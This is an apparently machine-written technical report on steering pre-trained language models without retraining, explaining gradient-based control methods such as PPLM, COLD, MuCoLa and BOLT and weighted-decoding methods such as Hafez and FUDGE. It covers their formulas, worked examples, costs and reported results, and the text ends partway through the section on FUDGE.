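# Gradient-Based Control and Weighted Decoding of Pre-trained Language Models: Cost, Overfitting and Dependence on the Base Model

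## Background: steering a language model without retraining it

Controlled text generation is the task of making a language model produce text with a chosen property, or attribute, such as a topic, a positive tone or an absence of insults. The usual starting point is a model already trained on a large body of general text, with no built-in way to control the attribute. Further training can add this control but has drawbacks, which two families of methods aim to avoid. Gradient-based control changes the model's internal state during generation. Weighted decoding instead rescales the model's output probabilities.

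The standard methods of both kinds date from about 2019 to 2021, and researchers tested them mostly on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 only continues the text it is given. Current chat models are also trained to follow instructions, so most users now steer them by asking. Work on the older methods has continued, though. *ECO Decoding* (2025), for example, applies weighted decoding to dialogue systems.

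### How the base model produces text

The base model, meaning the pre-trained model under control, is a Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them for GPT-2). At each position it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole text x is the product of these steps:

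p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The same formula is a recipe for generation: draw a token, append it, compute the next set of probabilities, draw again.

Inside a single step, the last layer of the network produces a logit for each token, an unnormalised score that can be any number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

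p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding a constant to one token's logit multiplies the ratio of its probability to any other token's by a fixed factor. Adding 2.3, for example, multiplies that ratio by about ten.

For every token, each layer of a Transformer computes two vectors, a key and a value. Later positions use the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to take information from them. Software caches both so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) writes this cache as Hₜ and describes generation as a function of the newest token and Hₜ. Everything the next prediction takes from the earlier text comes through the cache, so altering the cached keys and values can change how the text continues without changing any weights.

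The next token must then be chosen from the model's probabilities. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of asking for the capital of Australia. A well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne, Sydney and Perth, so random sampling will sometimes return a wrong city. Always taking the most probable token gets Canberra right, but it makes even large models repeat themselves in longer text. Top-k sampling is a common compromise that keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities and samples from them. Dathathri and colleagues used k = 10.

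### The control problem

Generation as described so far samples from p(x), the distribution of text in general. Control requires sampling from p(x | a), the distribution of text given that it has attribute a. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) adds that control should otherwise preserve p(x). Its example is a Spanish-to-English translation system that has to write formally while keeping the meaning of the Spanish.

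Bayes' rule connects the two distributions:

p(x | a) = p(x) · p(a | x) / p(a)

The denominator p(a) is the share of the base model's output that has the attribute. It is the same for every text, so it can be dropped when comparing texts, which leaves p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x). The base model supplies the first factor. The second is the probability that a given text has the attribute, which an attribute model such as a classifier or a list of topic words can estimate. Recognising a cheerful paragraph is much easier than writing one, so the attribute model can be tiny. The sentiment classifier that Dathathri and colleagues trained has roughly 1,000 parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million in the version of GPT-2 it steers.

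Suppose a neutral sentence is 40 times as probable as an enthusiastic one under the base model, and the attribute model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 of being positive. Multiplying the two factors gives the neutral sentence the higher score, 4 to 0.9. Many methods therefore include a control strength, a setting that determines how heavily the attribute counts. In *ECO Decoding* it is an exponent λ on the attribute probability. With λ = 2, the enthusiastic sentence scores higher, 0.81 to 0.4, and with λ = 0, only the base model counts. Any value other than 1 departs from Bayes' rule, which is why Yang and Klein didn't use a control strength in their poetry experiments.

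Rejection sampling is, in principle, a much simpler solution. It draws complete texts from the base model and keeps each with probability p(a | x), so the kept texts follow p(x | a) exactly. But it discards most samples when the attribute is rare. If 1 sample in 1,000 has the attribute, a success takes 1,000 tries on average, and 1,000 tries still fail to produce one about 37% of the time. For two independent attributes that rare, the average rises to a million tries.

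Dathathri and colleagues tested a milder version, in which they drew several texts from unsteered GPT-2 and kept the one that their attribute model scored highest. This hardly helped with topics, as human judges found 15.8% of the selected texts on topic, against 11.1% without selection. For sentiment, the share of texts with the intended sentiment rose from 19.3% to 41.5%. Dathathri and colleagues explain that GPT-2 produces, for instance, negative sentences fairly often anyway, so some of the drawn texts are likely to be suitable.

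### Training for the attribute instead

The alternative is to train a model of p(x | a) directly. Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by training it further, either on texts that have the attribute or with a reward for producing them. A class-conditional language model is trained on texts that each begin with a label for the attribute, and it learns to predict the next token from the label and the earlier tokens.

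CTRL, from Salesforce, is the standard example. Keskar and colleagues trained its 1.63 billion parameters from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text, with labels called control codes that mostly record where a text came from, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Given the opening words "A knife", the model produced a passage with a scream and a weeping spider under the horror code, and a satisfied customer's four-star review of a kitchen tool under the reviews code. Training took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU chips.

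Dathathri and colleagues grant that CTRL's results are of high quality because it is trained to model exactly p(x | a), but they object that someone has to fix the codes in advance and train a very large model. Fine-tuning takes less compute, but *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) lists its drawbacks: it needs plenty of data and a new round of training for each attribute or set of attributes, and it can harm the model's fluency and diversity. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) points out that the fine-tuning must also be repeated when a better base model appears. Texts that share an attribute usually share other features too, and Yang and Klein note how hard it is to teach a model the attribute alone. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, ran into this problem with a class-conditional model fine-tuned on film reviews. It controlled the sentiment of film reviews well enough, but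 it also tended to turn prompts on other subjects into film reviews.

### Two ways to intervene during generation

Gradient-based control changes a language model's internal state while keeping its weights fixed. An attribute model scores the text during generation. The gradient of that score gives the direction in which a small change to the internal state would raise the score fastest, and the method moves the state in that direction before generation continues. The best-known example is the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) by Dathathri and colleagues, which shifts the cached keys and values before each new token. Some later methods represent a draft of the whole text numerically and revise it using gradients. All of these methods need access to the base model's internals and a differentiable attribute model.

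Weighted decoding applies Bayes' rule one token at a time. It multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by a score for how well the text would fit the attribute with that token added, rescales the products to sum to 1, and samples the next token. In FUDGE, the score comes from a classifier that Yang and Klein trained on unfinished texts; in GeDi, it comes from a small class-conditional model. The method needs only the base model's next-token probabilities, and one attribute model can often be used with several base models. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* describes these advantages but also reports that the approach can slow generation considerably and often does worse than further training.

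Researchers disagree on where gradient methods end and weighted decoding begins. Yang and Klein separate fine-tuning, gradient methods and weighted decoding, much as above, and *Palette of Language Models* (2025) also separates gradient methods such as PPLM from methods built on Bayes' rule. Krause and colleagues use only two groups, training and guidance by a discriminator (a classifier for the attribute), and put both PPLM and weighted decoding in the second. *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) classes PPLM, GeDi and FUDGE as "post-processing". *LiFi* (Shi, Cai and Yang, 2024) and *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (2024) both list PPLM as weighted decoding. The most recent scheme, in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field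 Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026), puts PPLM under modification of the token distribution and GeDi under hybrids, because GeDi depends on a second model that must be fine-tuned first.

This report separates gradient-based control from weighted decoding because computing gradients at every step requires a different amount of computation and a different kind of model access than multiplying probabilities, and users would want to know about both differences. The groupings above are not wrong, however, and PPLM does sample from altered next-token probabilities. Here, gradient-based control means computing gradients of an attribute score during generation and using them to change internal states or a draft of the text. Weighted decoding means rescaling next-token probabilities before a token is chosen. Fine-tuning also uses gradients, but it applies them to the weights during training,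 so this report treats it as a separate category.

### The trade-offs and how researchers measure them

Fine-tuning a language model takes a lot of computation once, after which the model runs at normal speed. Steering avoids that training by leaving the base model unchanged, but it adds computation for every token generated, so which method takes less computation overall depends on how much text one wants.

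The attribute model can overfit because it usually learns from a small labelled dataset. For sentiment, the dataset commonly consists of sentences from film reviews. A classifier trained only on these may learn peculiarities of film reviews along with the signs of a positive tone, which would make its scores less reliable on a news story or a letter.

The base model's own probabilities also influence the result, an effect called base-distribution bias. In the formula p(x) · p(a | x), a text that is nearly impossible under the base model stays nearly impossible unless the attribute score outweighs that by a wide margin. A higher control strength can shift the balance, but *Efficient and Training-Free Control of Language Generation* (2022) warns that strong guidance drives the output off-distribution, and Dathathri and colleagues found that unchecked steering soon produces unrealistic text.

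Researchers measure the success of steering by attribute accuracy, the share of outputs that show the attribute according to human judges or a separate classifier. These two measures can differ a lot. On the same unsteered GPT-2 texts, Dathathri and colleagues' human judges found the target sentiment in 19.3% of cases and an external classifier found it in 52.2%. This is probably because a classifier trained to tell positive from negative reviews must label neutral text as one or the other, and so matches the target about half the time by chance. Classifiers also differ from one another. Lorandi and Belz describe three sentiment-control papers whose published percentages can't be compared because each paper used a different classifier and different test texts. To address this, Lorandi and Belz average the results of three classifiers.

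Fluency usually means perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, preferably one other than the model that produced it:

perplexity = (1 / [p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)])^(1/n)

A perplexity of 40 corresponds to an even choice among 40 tokens at each step. Researchers generally treat lower values as better, but Zhang and colleagues note that repetitive text also tends to have low perplexity. Unusual writing scores badly even when it is good. Yang and Klein measured a perplexity of 334 for the closing lines of Shakespeare's sonnets, against 44 for unsteered GPT-2. Many papers therefore add human ratings of fluency, for instance on a scale from 1 to 5.

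Dist-n measures the diversity of text by dividing the number of distinct n-grams, or runs of n words or tokens, by the total number of n-grams. "The cat saw the cat" has five words, three of them different, so its Dist-1 is 0.6. Three of its four word pairs are different, so its Dist-2 is 0.75. A score near zero suggests repetitive text. Dist-n tends to fall as a collection of text grows, because common words recur. Dathathri and colleagues collected fewer texts from CTRL than from their own method, and they attribute CTRL's higher Dist scores to that difference.

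## Gradient-based control, step by step

PPLM steers each token as GPT-2 generates it, whereas most later gradient methods revise a draft of the whole text. This lets them take later words into account, but they then have to turn the revised numbers back into words, which has proved hard to do correctly.

### How PPLM chooses a token

Suppose GPT-2 is continuing "The potato" and the text should be positive. Dathathri and colleagues produce each new token in six steps:

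1. GPT-2 reads the newest token and the cache Hₜ and computes probabilities for the next token. This is a forward pass.
2. The attribute model turns the result into a score, log p(a | x).
3. A backward pass runs through the same network in reverse and computes the gradient of the score with respect to the cache.
4. PPLM shifts the cache a short distance along the gradient. Steps 1 to 4 repeat between 3 and 10 times.
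5. GPT-2 makes a new forward pass with the altered cache.
6. PPLM samples a token from the new probabilities, and the process starts again for the token after it.

The shift in step 4 follows this formula:

ΔHₜ ← ΔHₜ + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | Hₜ + ΔHₜ)

Hₜ is the cache as GPT-2 computed it, and ΔHₜ is the total change so far, which starts at zero. The gradient with respect to ΔHₜ is g, and ‖g‖ is its length, which PPLM computes separately for each layer of the Transformer. The step size α sets the strength of control. The exponent γ determines how much the length of each step depends on ‖g‖. The step length is proportional to ‖g‖ when γ = 0 and is always α when γ = 1.

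For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues used ten repetitions with α = 0.03 and γ = 1. For topics, they used three repetitions with α = 0.01 and γ = 1.5, and replaced ‖g‖ with the largest gradient length since the start of the text. A topic word only has to appear somewhere in the passage, and this replacement makes the steps smaller at positions where one would fit poorly.

The altered cache stays in place for later tokens, so the text gradually shifts towards the attribute. For topics, PPLM changes only the entries for the five most recent tokens, which takes less computation and gave more fluent text. For sentiment, it changes the whole cache. PPLM recalculates its change for every token, whereas *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) makes a single precomputed change to the cache.

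### The two attribute models

The simpler attribute model is a list of topic words, w₁ to wₖ. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives them as the next token:

log p(a | x) = log (p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(wₖ))

If the words on a science list have a total probability of 0.04, the score is log 0.04, or about −3.2. The score covers only the next token, and the list requires no training.

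Raising the score also makes related words more likely. With the science list and the opening "The issue focused", Dathathri and colleagues obtained a passage in which a question that had puzzled philosophers came up before "laws", the first word from the list. This is probably because the cache influences the probabilities of many tokens at once. Adding a constant to the logits of the listed words would not change the relative probabilities of the other words.

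Large steps make the text repetitive. With a step size of α = 0.01, the potato passage discussed nutrition and research at Johns Hopkins University, but with α = 0.05 it soon just repeated the word "experiment". The text repeated itself much less when Dathathri and colleagues stopped the updates after the first 20 tokens.

The other attribute model is a single-layer classifier. At each position, GPT-2 produces a hidden vector, the list of numbers from which it computes the logits. The classifier averages these vectors over the text so far, multiplies the average by learned weights and converts the result into a probability for each class. The classifier is small because the vectors have only 1,024 entries in the version of GPT-2 that PPLM steers.

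The classifier can score the next token only after GPT-2 has processed it. If PPLM sampled that token, a tiny change to the cache would usually leave it the same and occasionally swap it for another, so the score would move in jumps and have no useful gradient. At this stage, PPLM instead feeds GPT-2 the average of all token embeddings (the learned vectors that represent tokens), weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If "delicious" has a probability of 0.6 and "bland" 0.4, GPT-2 receives 0.6 times the embedding of "delicious" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "bland".

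This soft embedding matches no real word, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that it gives a biased estimate. But it changes smoothly with the cache, so the backward pass can go through it. They considered choosing the highest-scoring token instead, but that would have reduced the variety of the text and might have degraded it. Two standard techniques for getting gradients through random choices would have slowed convergence. The soft embedding also covers only one token ahead, so PPLM can't steer a sentence that begins badly toward a positive ending planned in advance.

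### Keeping the text fluent

If nothing limits the updates, the score keeps rising while the text gets worse. The classifier was trained on hidden vectors from real sentences, but the gradient can push the cache into states that no real sentence would produce, where a high score no longer indicates a positive text. Similarly, optimisation can find meaningless patterns that image classifiers label with great confidence. Dathathri and colleagues use three safeguards against this problem.

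The first is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the modified probabilities p̃ and the original probabilities p, a common form is

KL = Σ p̃(v) · log (p̃(v) / p(v))

where the sum runs over all tokens v. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. PPLM subtracts 0.01 times the divergence from the attribute score before it computes the gradient, so each update also pulls the model back towards its original predictions.

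The second safeguard, geometric fusion, combines the two distributions just before sampling:

p_final(v) ∝ p̃(v)^γ_gm · p(v)^(1 − γ_gm)

γ_gm ranges from 0, where only the original distribution is used, to 1, where only the modified one is. Dathathri and colleagues found that values between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well.

The third is to generate several passages and select from them. For topics and sentiment, PPLM generates passages in batches of ten, discards those with an average Dist score below 0.85 or 0.9, and ranks the rest by attribute score. Because the same attribute model steers the text and scores it, ranking can't correct that model's mistakes and may favour passages that score well because of them.

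Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) refine the KL penalty in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. They add optimised vectors to the hidden states just before the logits, with a penalty that estimates how sensitive the output distribution is to a shift in each direction. They prove that, for small shifts, the penalty's gradient approximates that of the KL divergence over the whole text.

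### A two-word example

Suppose that only two words can come next and that the wanted word's logit is 2 lower than the other's. Its probability is then 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.119. Let the attribute score be the log-probability of the wanted word, as with a one-word list. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the updates change the difference d between the two logits directly, without a cache. The gradient of log p with respect to d is 1 − p. Three steps of size 1 without normalisation give:

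| | Logit difference d | Probability p | Gradient 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2.000 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| After step 1 | −1.119 | 0.246 | 0.754 |
| After step 2 | −0.365 | 0.410 | 0.590 |
| After step 3 | 0.225 | 0.556 | 0.444 |

The steps shrink as the word becomes more probable. With γ = 1, each step would raise d by 1, and the probability would rise faster, to 0.269, 0.500 and 0.731.

For two words, geometric fusion is a weighted average of the old and new logit differences. With an exponent of 0.9, this average is 0.9 · 0.225 + 0.1 · (−2), or almost exactly zero, so the probability returns to about 0.50. The KL penalty has much less effect here. After the third step, it pulls d back with a strength of about 0.005, while the attribute score pulls it up with a strength of 0.444. In a real model, the balance depends on how the cache affects tens of thousands of tokens.

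Fusion also does fairly little to limit extreme changes. If the updates raise a token's probability from one in a million to one in two, fusion with an exponent of 0.9 still leaves it with about 27% of that new value before rescaling.

### Revising a whole draft

PPLM can't change a token once it has generated it, which is a drawback when the attribute depends on the whole text or when some later words are already fixed. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of filling the gap in "The ___ has eight legs", where the useful information comes after the gap. The paper's method, COLD, and several later ones start with a complete draft and improve all of it at once.

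These methods express what they want from a text y as an energy function, in which lower values are better:

E(y) = −(λ₁ · f₁(y) + λ₂ · f₂(y) + …)

Each f measures one desired quality, such as fluency or positive sentiment, and each λ is its weight. The energy defines a probability distribution over texts:

p(y) = exp(−E(y)) / Z

If f₁ is the base model's log-probability, with weight 1, and f₂ is the log-probability of the attribute, with weight λ, then exp(−E(y)) equals p(y) · p(a | y)^λ, the product from Bayes' rule with control strength λ. The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing Z would require the energy of every possible text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens.

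Langevin dynamics is a way to sample from such a distribution without knowing Z. It starts from some point and repeats one update many times:

y ← y − η · ∇E(y) + ε

The gradient term, with step size η, moves the draft towards lower energy, and ε adds random noise. Without noise, the draft would settle at a nearby energy minimum, so the same start would always give the same text. With the right amount of noise and gradually shrinking steps, the procedure visits regions in proportion to their probability. This guarantee holds for continuous quantities, such as pixel brightness. It does not apply directly to text, which consists of separate tokens with no intermediate values between, for example, "cat" and "dog".

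COLD works around this by representing each position in the draft as a full set of logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. A draft of twenty tokens takes about a million numbers. The fluency part of the energy compares the probabilities at each position with those the base model predicts from the soft tokens before it. Other parts can reward particular keywords, or a draft that makes a fixed ending more likely. Qin and colleagues started from the base model's most probable continuation and ran 2,000 updates. They lowered the noise in stages, from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.01 after 1,500 updates.

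COLD converts the finished draft into words from left to right. At each position, it takes the k tokens to which the base model gives the highest probability after the words already chosen, and picks the one with the highest logit in the draft. Picking the highest logit from the whole vocabulary can give clumsy text, because the various goals compete with fluency. For tasks with required keywords, Qin and colleagues add those words to the candidates, since the base model might otherwise exclude them. They also saw the goals compete when people rated sentences bridging the beginning and end of a story. Removing any one of three constraints raised the grammar rating from 4.17 to between 4.35 and 4.61 out of 5, but slightly lowered the rating for the coherence of the whole story.

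*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduces MuCoLa, which represents each position by an embedding instead of a set of logits. For GPT-2 Large, the model they steered, this reduces the 50,000 numbers per token to 1,280. After every update, MuCoLa replaces each vector with the nearest embedding of a real token, so the draft always consists of words. When Kumar and colleagues left out this projection, most of the low-energy results were garbled, the same kind of failure as PPLM's fooling examples.

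MuCoLa also avoids fixed weights. The user sets a threshold for each constraint, such as a toxicity probability below 0.1, and the method adjusts a multiplier for that constraint. The multiplier grows while the text violates the threshold and shrinks towards zero once the text meets it. As the multiplier approaches zero, only the base model's log-probability is left in the energy, so in principle the attribute stops distorting the text. The attribute model must use the same embeddings as the base model, so Kumar and colleagues had to train their classifier with GPT-2's embeddings.

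Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *BOLT*, trace the slowness and awkward wording of both methods to the way they treat positions in a draft. COLD and MuCoLa update all positions together, although each word in a fluent sentence depends on the ones before it. BOLT lets the base model write from left to right as usual and adds an adjustable bias to its logits at each position t:

new logits = original logits + (1 − t / L) · bias

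L is the length of the text. The weight on the bias falls from the start of the text to the end because early changes already influence everything that follows. After each complete draft, BOLT computes the energy, adjusts the biases by gradient descent and has the base model write a new draft. It stops when the text meets the constraint or it reaches a limit on the number of drafts. Here too, choosing a token breaks the gradient, so BOLT uses a straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the single most probable token, while the backward pass treats that choice as if it were the continuous logits. Like weighted decoding, BOLT changes logits, but it computes the changes from gradients of a score for the whole text.

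In a sentiment test by Liu and colleagues, human judges chose BOLT's text as the most fluent in 74.4% of cases, against 10.0% for MuCoLa. Judges found the intended sentiment slightly more often in MuCoLa's output, 65.0% to 56.7%, but part of that success came with less readable text, such as a positive continuation of "The chicken" that mostly repeated the word "very". BOLT did worse on a test that required an average of 4.5 keywords per sentence, where its perplexity was 34.6, compared with 18.6 for COLD and 25.9 for MuCoLa. Liu and colleagues explain that including so many keywords takes more rounds of adjustment, which disrupt the base model's normal writing.

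### Why the early samplers miss their target

COLD and MuCoLa are designed to sample text from the distribution that the energy defines. *Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024) shows that neither does so, even with unlimited time.

COLD samples a point in a continuous space and then converts it to words. As a result, a word's probability depends on how many close neighbours it has, which should make no difference. Du and colleagues imagine a one-word text in which "water" and "beer" have equal energy, so they should be equally common. A continuous sampler lands near each about equally often, but "beer" has close neighbours, such as "booze" and "hooch", and some points near "beer" become those words instead. If the region divides evenly among "beer" and three slang terms, "beer" comes up only a quarter as often as "water".

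A short proof shows that MuCoLa cannot sample correctly for every energy function. Because MuCoLa returns to real embeddings after every update, its behaviour depends only on the gradients of the energy at those embeddings, not on the energy itself. If the gradient is zero at two words, their energies could be 0 and 0, in which case each should appear half the time, or 0 and 5, in which case the first should appear 99.3% of the time. MuCoLa behaves the same way in both cases. Infinitely many energy functions share any given set of gradients at the embeddings, and MuCoLa can be correct for at most one of the resulting distributions.

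Du and colleagues also tested samplers on a miniature language with two words and texts five words long. Only 32 texts are possible, so they could calculate the correct distribution exactly. A sampler modelled on COLD ended up far from that distribution. MuCoLa came fairly close for some step sizes but didn't match it for any. They found a similar fault in structured Voronoi sampling, an earlier method by three of the same researchers. It leaves out integrals that it needs because they are infeasible to compute for real language models.

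The standard remedy for a biased sampler is the Metropolis–Hastings test. The sampler proposes a change from the current text x to a new text x′ and accepts it with probability

min(1, [p(x′) · q(x | x′)] / [p(x) · q(x′ | x)])

Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. The unknown constant Z appears in both p(x′) and p(x) and cancels out. Suppose a move is equally likely in both directions. If it raises the energy by 2, the test accepts it with probability e⁻², or about 14%, and if it lowers the energy, the test always accepts it. But the test requires the value of q, and computing q for MuCoLa would mean adding up the probabilities of all the noise vectors that land nearest to the proposed word's embedding, which is infeasible in so many dimensions.

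Du and colleagues solve this by dropping the continuous step. Their sampler assigns a probability directly to each candidate text:

q(x′ | x) ∝ exp(−½ · ∇U(x) · (x′ − x) − (1 / 2α) · ‖x′ − x‖ₚᵖ)

U is the energy, and x and x′ are the embeddings of the two texts. The first term uses the gradient to predict the change in energy. The second term makes distant candidates less likely, because the prediction is reliable only for small changes. The expression separates into one factor for each position, so q is easy to compute and the sampler can propose new words at all positions in parallel. The number of near neighbours a word like "beer" has also no longer affects how often the test accepts a move.

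Skipping the test and taking very small steps instead is useless in practice. Du and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of energy functions, the error vanishes as the step size α approaches zero, but they also prove that the time needed to reach the right distribution grows exponentially with 1/α. Late in the process, their sampler rarely changes more than one word and about 15% of its proposals leave the text unchanged, so they switch at that stage to a second sampler that works on one position at a time and always proposes a different word.

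With the combined method, a separate classifier found the intended sentiment in 96% of the texts, compared with 66% for MuCoLa and 55% for unsteered GPT-2. Perplexity was 23.6, close to unsteered GPT-2's 21.3 and far below MuCoLa's 85.7. These figures don't isolate the benefit of correct sampling. As Du and colleagues point out, an incorrect sampler may reach good texts sooner, and its bias may compensate for a flawed energy function. But in Liu and colleagues' sentiment test, MuCoLa scored 86.6% on an external classifier, with a perplexity of 11.4, so its results depend heavily on the prompts, classifiers and settings. The mathematical result doesn't depend on these experiments, but it guarantees the right distribution only in the limit of many steps. The samplers also need a fixed text length, because they can replace words but can't insert or delete them.

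### Gradients that choose tokens

Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, combine left-to-right writing, as in BOLT, with gradient updates that choose actual tokens. Their method uses two sequences of equal length. One is the response Y. The other is a sequence of bias tokens B, which doesn't have to be fluent and serves only as a guide. The target is a joint distribution for a prompt X:

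P(Y, B | X) ∝ P_LM(Y | X, B) · exp(f(B | X))

The first factor is the base model's distribution over responses, as influenced by the bias tokens, and f measures how well those tokens satisfy the constraint.

The method alternates between the two sequences. It first copies the current response into B and uses the gradient of f to give each possible replacement token a probability, then draws a new bias token for every position. Next, the base model writes a new response from left to right. At each position it chooses the token j with the highest value of

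zⱼ − w · r · ‖e(b) − e(j)‖²

where zⱼ is the usual logit, e(b) and e(j) are the embeddings of the bias token and the candidate, w is the control strength, and r scales the penalty to match the logits. A bias token such as "delicious" thus also favours words with similar embeddings, and the base model can choose whichever fits the sentence. After a set number of rounds, the method returns the response that best satisfies the constraint.

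BOLT changed fewer words with each round and its perplexity rose, while Pynadath and Zhang's method kept changing words at a steady rate and its perplexity stayed stable. They attribute the difference to the size of the updates, since a small change to a continuous bias often leaves every word the same, while a new bias token can change several. Their method is also faster because it doesn't need to backpropagate through the generation of the whole text. On positive sentiment, it scored 0.975 with one external classifier, compared with 0.878 for BOLT and 0.899 for MuCoLa. Its perplexity was 11.8, slightly worse than BOLT's 9.9 but much better than MuCoLa's 34.8.

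The method achieves these gains without solving the problem that Du and colleagues identified. It approximates the distribution of the bias tokens with a single step, always takes the top-scoring word when writing the response, and returns only the best result, so it is better understood as a search for good texts than as an exact sampler. Pynadath and Zhang haven't tested it with several constraints at once.

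Other researchers have applied the same ideas to reward models, which score responses for qualities such as helpfulness or safety. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEA, which uses Langevin updates on the logits of a whole response, much like COLD. Its target distribution is proportional to p(y) · exp(α · r(y)), where r is the reward and α its weight. Yuan and colleagues argue that revising every position together lets the model recover from a harmful opening, which a left-to-right method would tend to continue. They found that starting from random noise was slow, so they start from one of the base model's responses and usually stop before the process converges. The theoretical guarantee for Langevin dynamics therefore doesn't apply, even without the problem of turning logits into words.

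Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, report that SEA's direct changes to the logits often produce incoherent text, and in their tests its answers scored lower for helpfulness than those of the unsteered model. They intervene only where the base model is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

entropy = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

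The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. When the entropy exceeds a threshold, the method uses the reward model's gradient to select a single "nudging token" and inserts it before the base model continues writing. Lin and Zhang always take the top-ranked token, because drawing one at random made the output unstable. They attribute this instability to noise in the token-level gradients of large reward models. At each high-entropy point, the method tries several nudging tokens in turn, lets the base model write a segment after each, and keeps the segment with the highest reward.

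## Weighted decoding, step by step

Early versions of weighted decoding scored single words. Later ones estimate how the whole text will turn out, which is harder because the model hasn't generated most of it yet.

### From word bonuses to discriminators

Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, used word scores to let people adjust the style of computer-written poems. Their base model was a recurrent neural network, the usual design for language models before the Transformer. The program writes by beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once, extends each by one word and retains the extensions with the highest scores. A candidate word w gets the score

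score(text so far) + log p(w) + Σᵢ λᵢ · fᵢ(w)

Each fᵢ measures one of eight features of the word, and λᵢ is the weight of that feature. Some features check whether the word is on a topic list, is a swear word, repeats an earlier word or begins with the same consonant sound as the word before it. A word the user requests gets a bonus of 5, and one the user wants to avoid gets −5. Because the score is a logarithm, a bonus of 5 has the same effect on the score as multiplying the word's probability by e⁵, or about 148. In one example, a user raised the weights for positive sentiment and alliteration, and "A lonely part of you and me tonight" became "A lovely dream of you and me tonight".

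The drawback, according to *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), is that the attribute has to be a property of single words. Anyone who wants a polite reply must first translate politeness into features of words. The bonus also applies only when a listed word is itself a candidate. If the list for a space topic contains "Earth", the words that would lead up to a natural mention of Earth get no bonus, so the method can only insert "Earth" where the base model found it unlikely. Related words outside the list, such as "telescope", become slightly less likely because the listed words take a larger share of the total probability. PPLM's changes to the cache, by contrast, also made related words more likely.

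Yang and Klein tried several bonuses with GPT-2 and a list of fantasy words:

| Bonus | Increase relative to unlisted words | Different listed words per text | Dist-1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 times | 0.02 | 0.36 | 34.9 |
| 4 | 55 times | 0.57 | 0.33 | 34.7 |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 1.90 | 0.04 | 14.5 |
| 16 | 8.9 million times | 2.32 | 0.01 | 8.4 |

A bonus of 2 had almost no effect, probably because they sampled from only the ten most probable tokens and the listed words rarely ranked among them, even with the bonus. At 8 the text became highly repetitive, although its perplexity improved. They settled on 4, but that value also sharply reduced diversity on their seven test topics, with a Dist-1 of 0.16 against 0.35 for unsteered GPT-2.

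They also tested whether steering spread to the rest of the topic. For each listed word, they found the unlisted word closest in meaning, excluding variants such as plurals, and counted how many of these unlisted words appeared. Texts written with the bonus contained 0.14 of them on average, fewer than the 0.22 in unsteered texts.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, replaced word features with neural networks that read the text so far. Their aim was to improve long passages in general, with no particular topic or tone in mind. One discriminator penalises unnatural repetition, and another penalises sentences that contradict or merely restate earlier ones. The other two judge relevance to the opening passage and resemblance to human word choice. For an opening x and a continuation y, the total score is

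log p(y | x) + Σₖ λₖ · sₖ(x, y)

where sₖ is the score from discriminator k. The program learns the weights λₖ by comparing the total score of its own continuation with that of the human-written one and narrowing the gap. During beam search it keeps ten partial texts and extends each with the base model's ten most probable next words. It then scores all 100 results and draws ten of them at random, favouring high scores. Holtzman and colleagues had considered searching with the language model alone and rescoring only the finished candidates, but these were too similar for the discriminators to make much difference.

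The discriminators have to score unfinished text during the search, so Holtzman and colleagues trained three of them on continuations cut off at various lengths. This training doesn't work for contradiction, because the end of a sentence can reverse its relation to earlier sentences. The contradiction discriminator therefore scores only complete sentences, and the search keeps using its last score until the next sentence ends.

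### FUDGE: predicting the finished text

FUDGE, the method of Yang and Klein, applies Bayes' rule to the next token, given the text so far, or prefix:

P(token | prefix, a) = P(a | prefix, token) · P(token | prefix) / P(a | prefix)

Dropping the denominator, as before, leaves

P(token | prefix, a) ∝ P(a | prefix, token) · P(token | prefix)

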